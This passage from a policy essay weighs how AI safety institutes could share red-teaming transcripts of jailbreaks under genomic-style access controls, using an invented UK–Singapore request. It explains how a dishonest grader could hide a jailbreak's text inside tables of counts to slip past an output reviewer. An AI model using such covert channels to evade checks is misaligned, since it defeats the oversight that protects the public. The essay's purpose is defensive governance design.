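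These ideas remain untested, and the levels rest on the assumption that data about a virus's effects are more dangerous than its genome alone. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and that the levels would need revising if this proved to be generally possible. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, examines how the scheme would have worked early in the pandemic. The proposal would lift restrictions for pathogens causing a significant outbreak, but someone would first have to decide that the outbreak was significant.

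Evaluators could also restrict only a small part of their data. In a set of 1,000 red-teaming transcripts, most may be refusals, which could go to every member of the Network, while the few that contain working attacks stay under tight control. But some of the safeguards for virus data would not work for evaluators. Download limits make theft of virus data harder because the data are most useful for training a model in bulk. They would not stop someone from taking a single sentence that defeats a model's safeguards, which is dangerous on its own.

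### A request from Singapore

In this invented case, UK AISI holds 1,000 transcripts of its attempts to make an American company's released model help with cyberattacks. An evaluator at Singapore's institute wants to know how many of the harmful answers began with a warning, because her automated grader tends to pass such answers. She could start from a real memorandum between the two governments, which covers frameworks for sharing information and for intellectual property rights. MDDI's *New Singapore-UK Agreement to Strengthen Global AI Safety and Governance* (2024) announces the memorandum but does not describe the frameworks.

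The table marks a step "tried" if someone has done it with AI evaluation records, "proposed" if someone has published the idea for such records or for other dangerous data, and "inferred" if it comes only from practice with other kinds of data.

| Step | What happens | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Use codes | UK AISI labels the transcripts "safety research", "Network members only", "no model training" and "not before release" | Inferred |
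| Committee | A British committee reviews her request within ten working days | Vetting proposed, committee inferred |
| Credential | Singapore's institute confirms her identity, and a signed approval expires after three months | Inferred |
| Environment | Her grader runs on a British platform, and she never sees the transcripts | Analysis tried with exchanged files, platform proposed |
| Output check | A reviewer releases a table of counts and no quoted text | Proposed |
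| Log | Both institutes keep a record of her request, code and results | Proposed |
| Sanction | A breach costs her, and perhaps her institute, further access | Inferred |

The codes would settle the easy questions. Her project is safety research, her institute belongs to the Network, and the company has released the model. The code for Network members would exclude Chinese institutes, much as NIH's ban does. With ten institutes, codes would save little work. Even in genomics, *Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data* found that only 43 per cent of the committee members who answered its survey expected DUO to shorten the process.

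The committee would make the same three checks as a genomic one, and should also ask whether counts would answer her question.

The most contentious question is whether the American company should have a veto. The company supplied the model on the understanding that the institute would protect its secrets, and it may stop cooperating if results are shared without its agreement. But the company is also the one being tested, and a veto would let it keep unfavourable evidence from other governments. It could refuse Singapore while agreeing to a friendlier institute. A fairer rule would let the company object on stated grounds, such as a trade secret or an unfixed weakness, and leave the decision to the committee, with an appeal to someone outside both organisations. UK AISI would have to write this rule into its contract before testing. If the contract already requires the company's consent,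 the committee cannot override a refusal.

The credential could be very simple. UK AISI needs to know that the applicant works for Singapore's institute and to hear promptly if she leaves. A named account and a monthly confirmation that she still works there would be enough, without brokers or visa issuers.

The evaluator should not read the most dangerous transcripts directly, because a one-sentence jailbreak is much easier to memorise from a screen than a genome. She would instead send her grader for British staff to run. If the grader is an AI model, it should be an open-weight one that runs on the platform, so that the transcripts stay there. British staff should also check some of the grader's decisions by hand, because she can't see its mistakes.

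The output check would need to cover her code as well as her results, because a dishonest program can hide text in numbers. A 200-character jailbreak contains about 950 bits of information if each character is a letter or a space. A count between 0 and 1,000 can carry almost ten bits, so a table of 100 counts could hold the whole jailbreak. A reviewer who saw only the table would have no reason to be suspicious.

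Logs would be easier to review than UK Biobank's, since one person could read the full record of perhaps 20 requests a month. Sanctions would be harder to impose. A biobank can ban a hospital with little political difficulty, but excluding a government institute would be a diplomatic act, and the memorandum is unlikely to support a claim for damages. The most useful remedy would be a duty to report a leak within 24 hours so that the company could fix the weakness, which is not possible for a patient whose genome leaks.

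She might learn that the model gave 48 harmful answers and that 31 of them began with a warning, which would be enough to adjust her grader. For one request, UK AISI could get the same result by running her program and emailing the table. The formal steps become worthwhile if requests are frequent, or if companies and the American government will not allow sharing without written rules.

### Verdicts by kind of material

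Genomic arrangements suit red-teaming results best, though only in a reduced form. The most useful parts are a common data use agreement, a platform that keeps the transcripts in place, an output check for dangerous content, and approvals that expire. A network of ten institutes can do without researcher passports and a large vocabulary of data use codes. This applies to unclassified tests of released models, and to questions that can be answered with counts. Institutes should send working attacks to the developer, and to other governments only if those governments have a specific need for them. The institutes could first try the whole process on transcripts from an open-weight model, because they would probably not need the developer's permission to share them.

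The genomic model fits only the later stages of handling incident data. A committee that takes 14 working days would have been too slow in July 2026, when UK AISI needed a warning within a day. Cybersecurity offers a better precedent. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes an AI version of an Information Sharing and Analysis Center, a body through which companies in one industry warn one another about attacks. It would offer anonymous reporting, combined statistics and different levels of access for different members. The proposal also lists legal barriers that genomic researchers seldom face, including competition law and fear of liability. It suggests rules to protect those who report in good faith. Anonymity would work poorly with so few developers. Controlled access would still suit the full logs behind each alert, which investigators may need for months and which can reveal security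 flaws.

Genomic arrangements would add least to model access, which is already federated. Evaluators lack a way to hide their questions, proof of which version they tested, and a right of access. Small pilots with Gemini suggest that enclaves can help with the first two. Access tiers could help developers decide whom to admit. NTI's *A framework for managed access to biological AI tools* recommends matching access to a tool's risk and verifying users, while keeping access fair. But a tier or a visa can't oblige a developer to open its model. UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* listed shared model access as part of the two institutes' 2024 agreement, but that did not prevent the White House's request in September 2026. To gain a right of access, evaluators would need legislation or government contracts that make outside testing a condition of buying a company's models.
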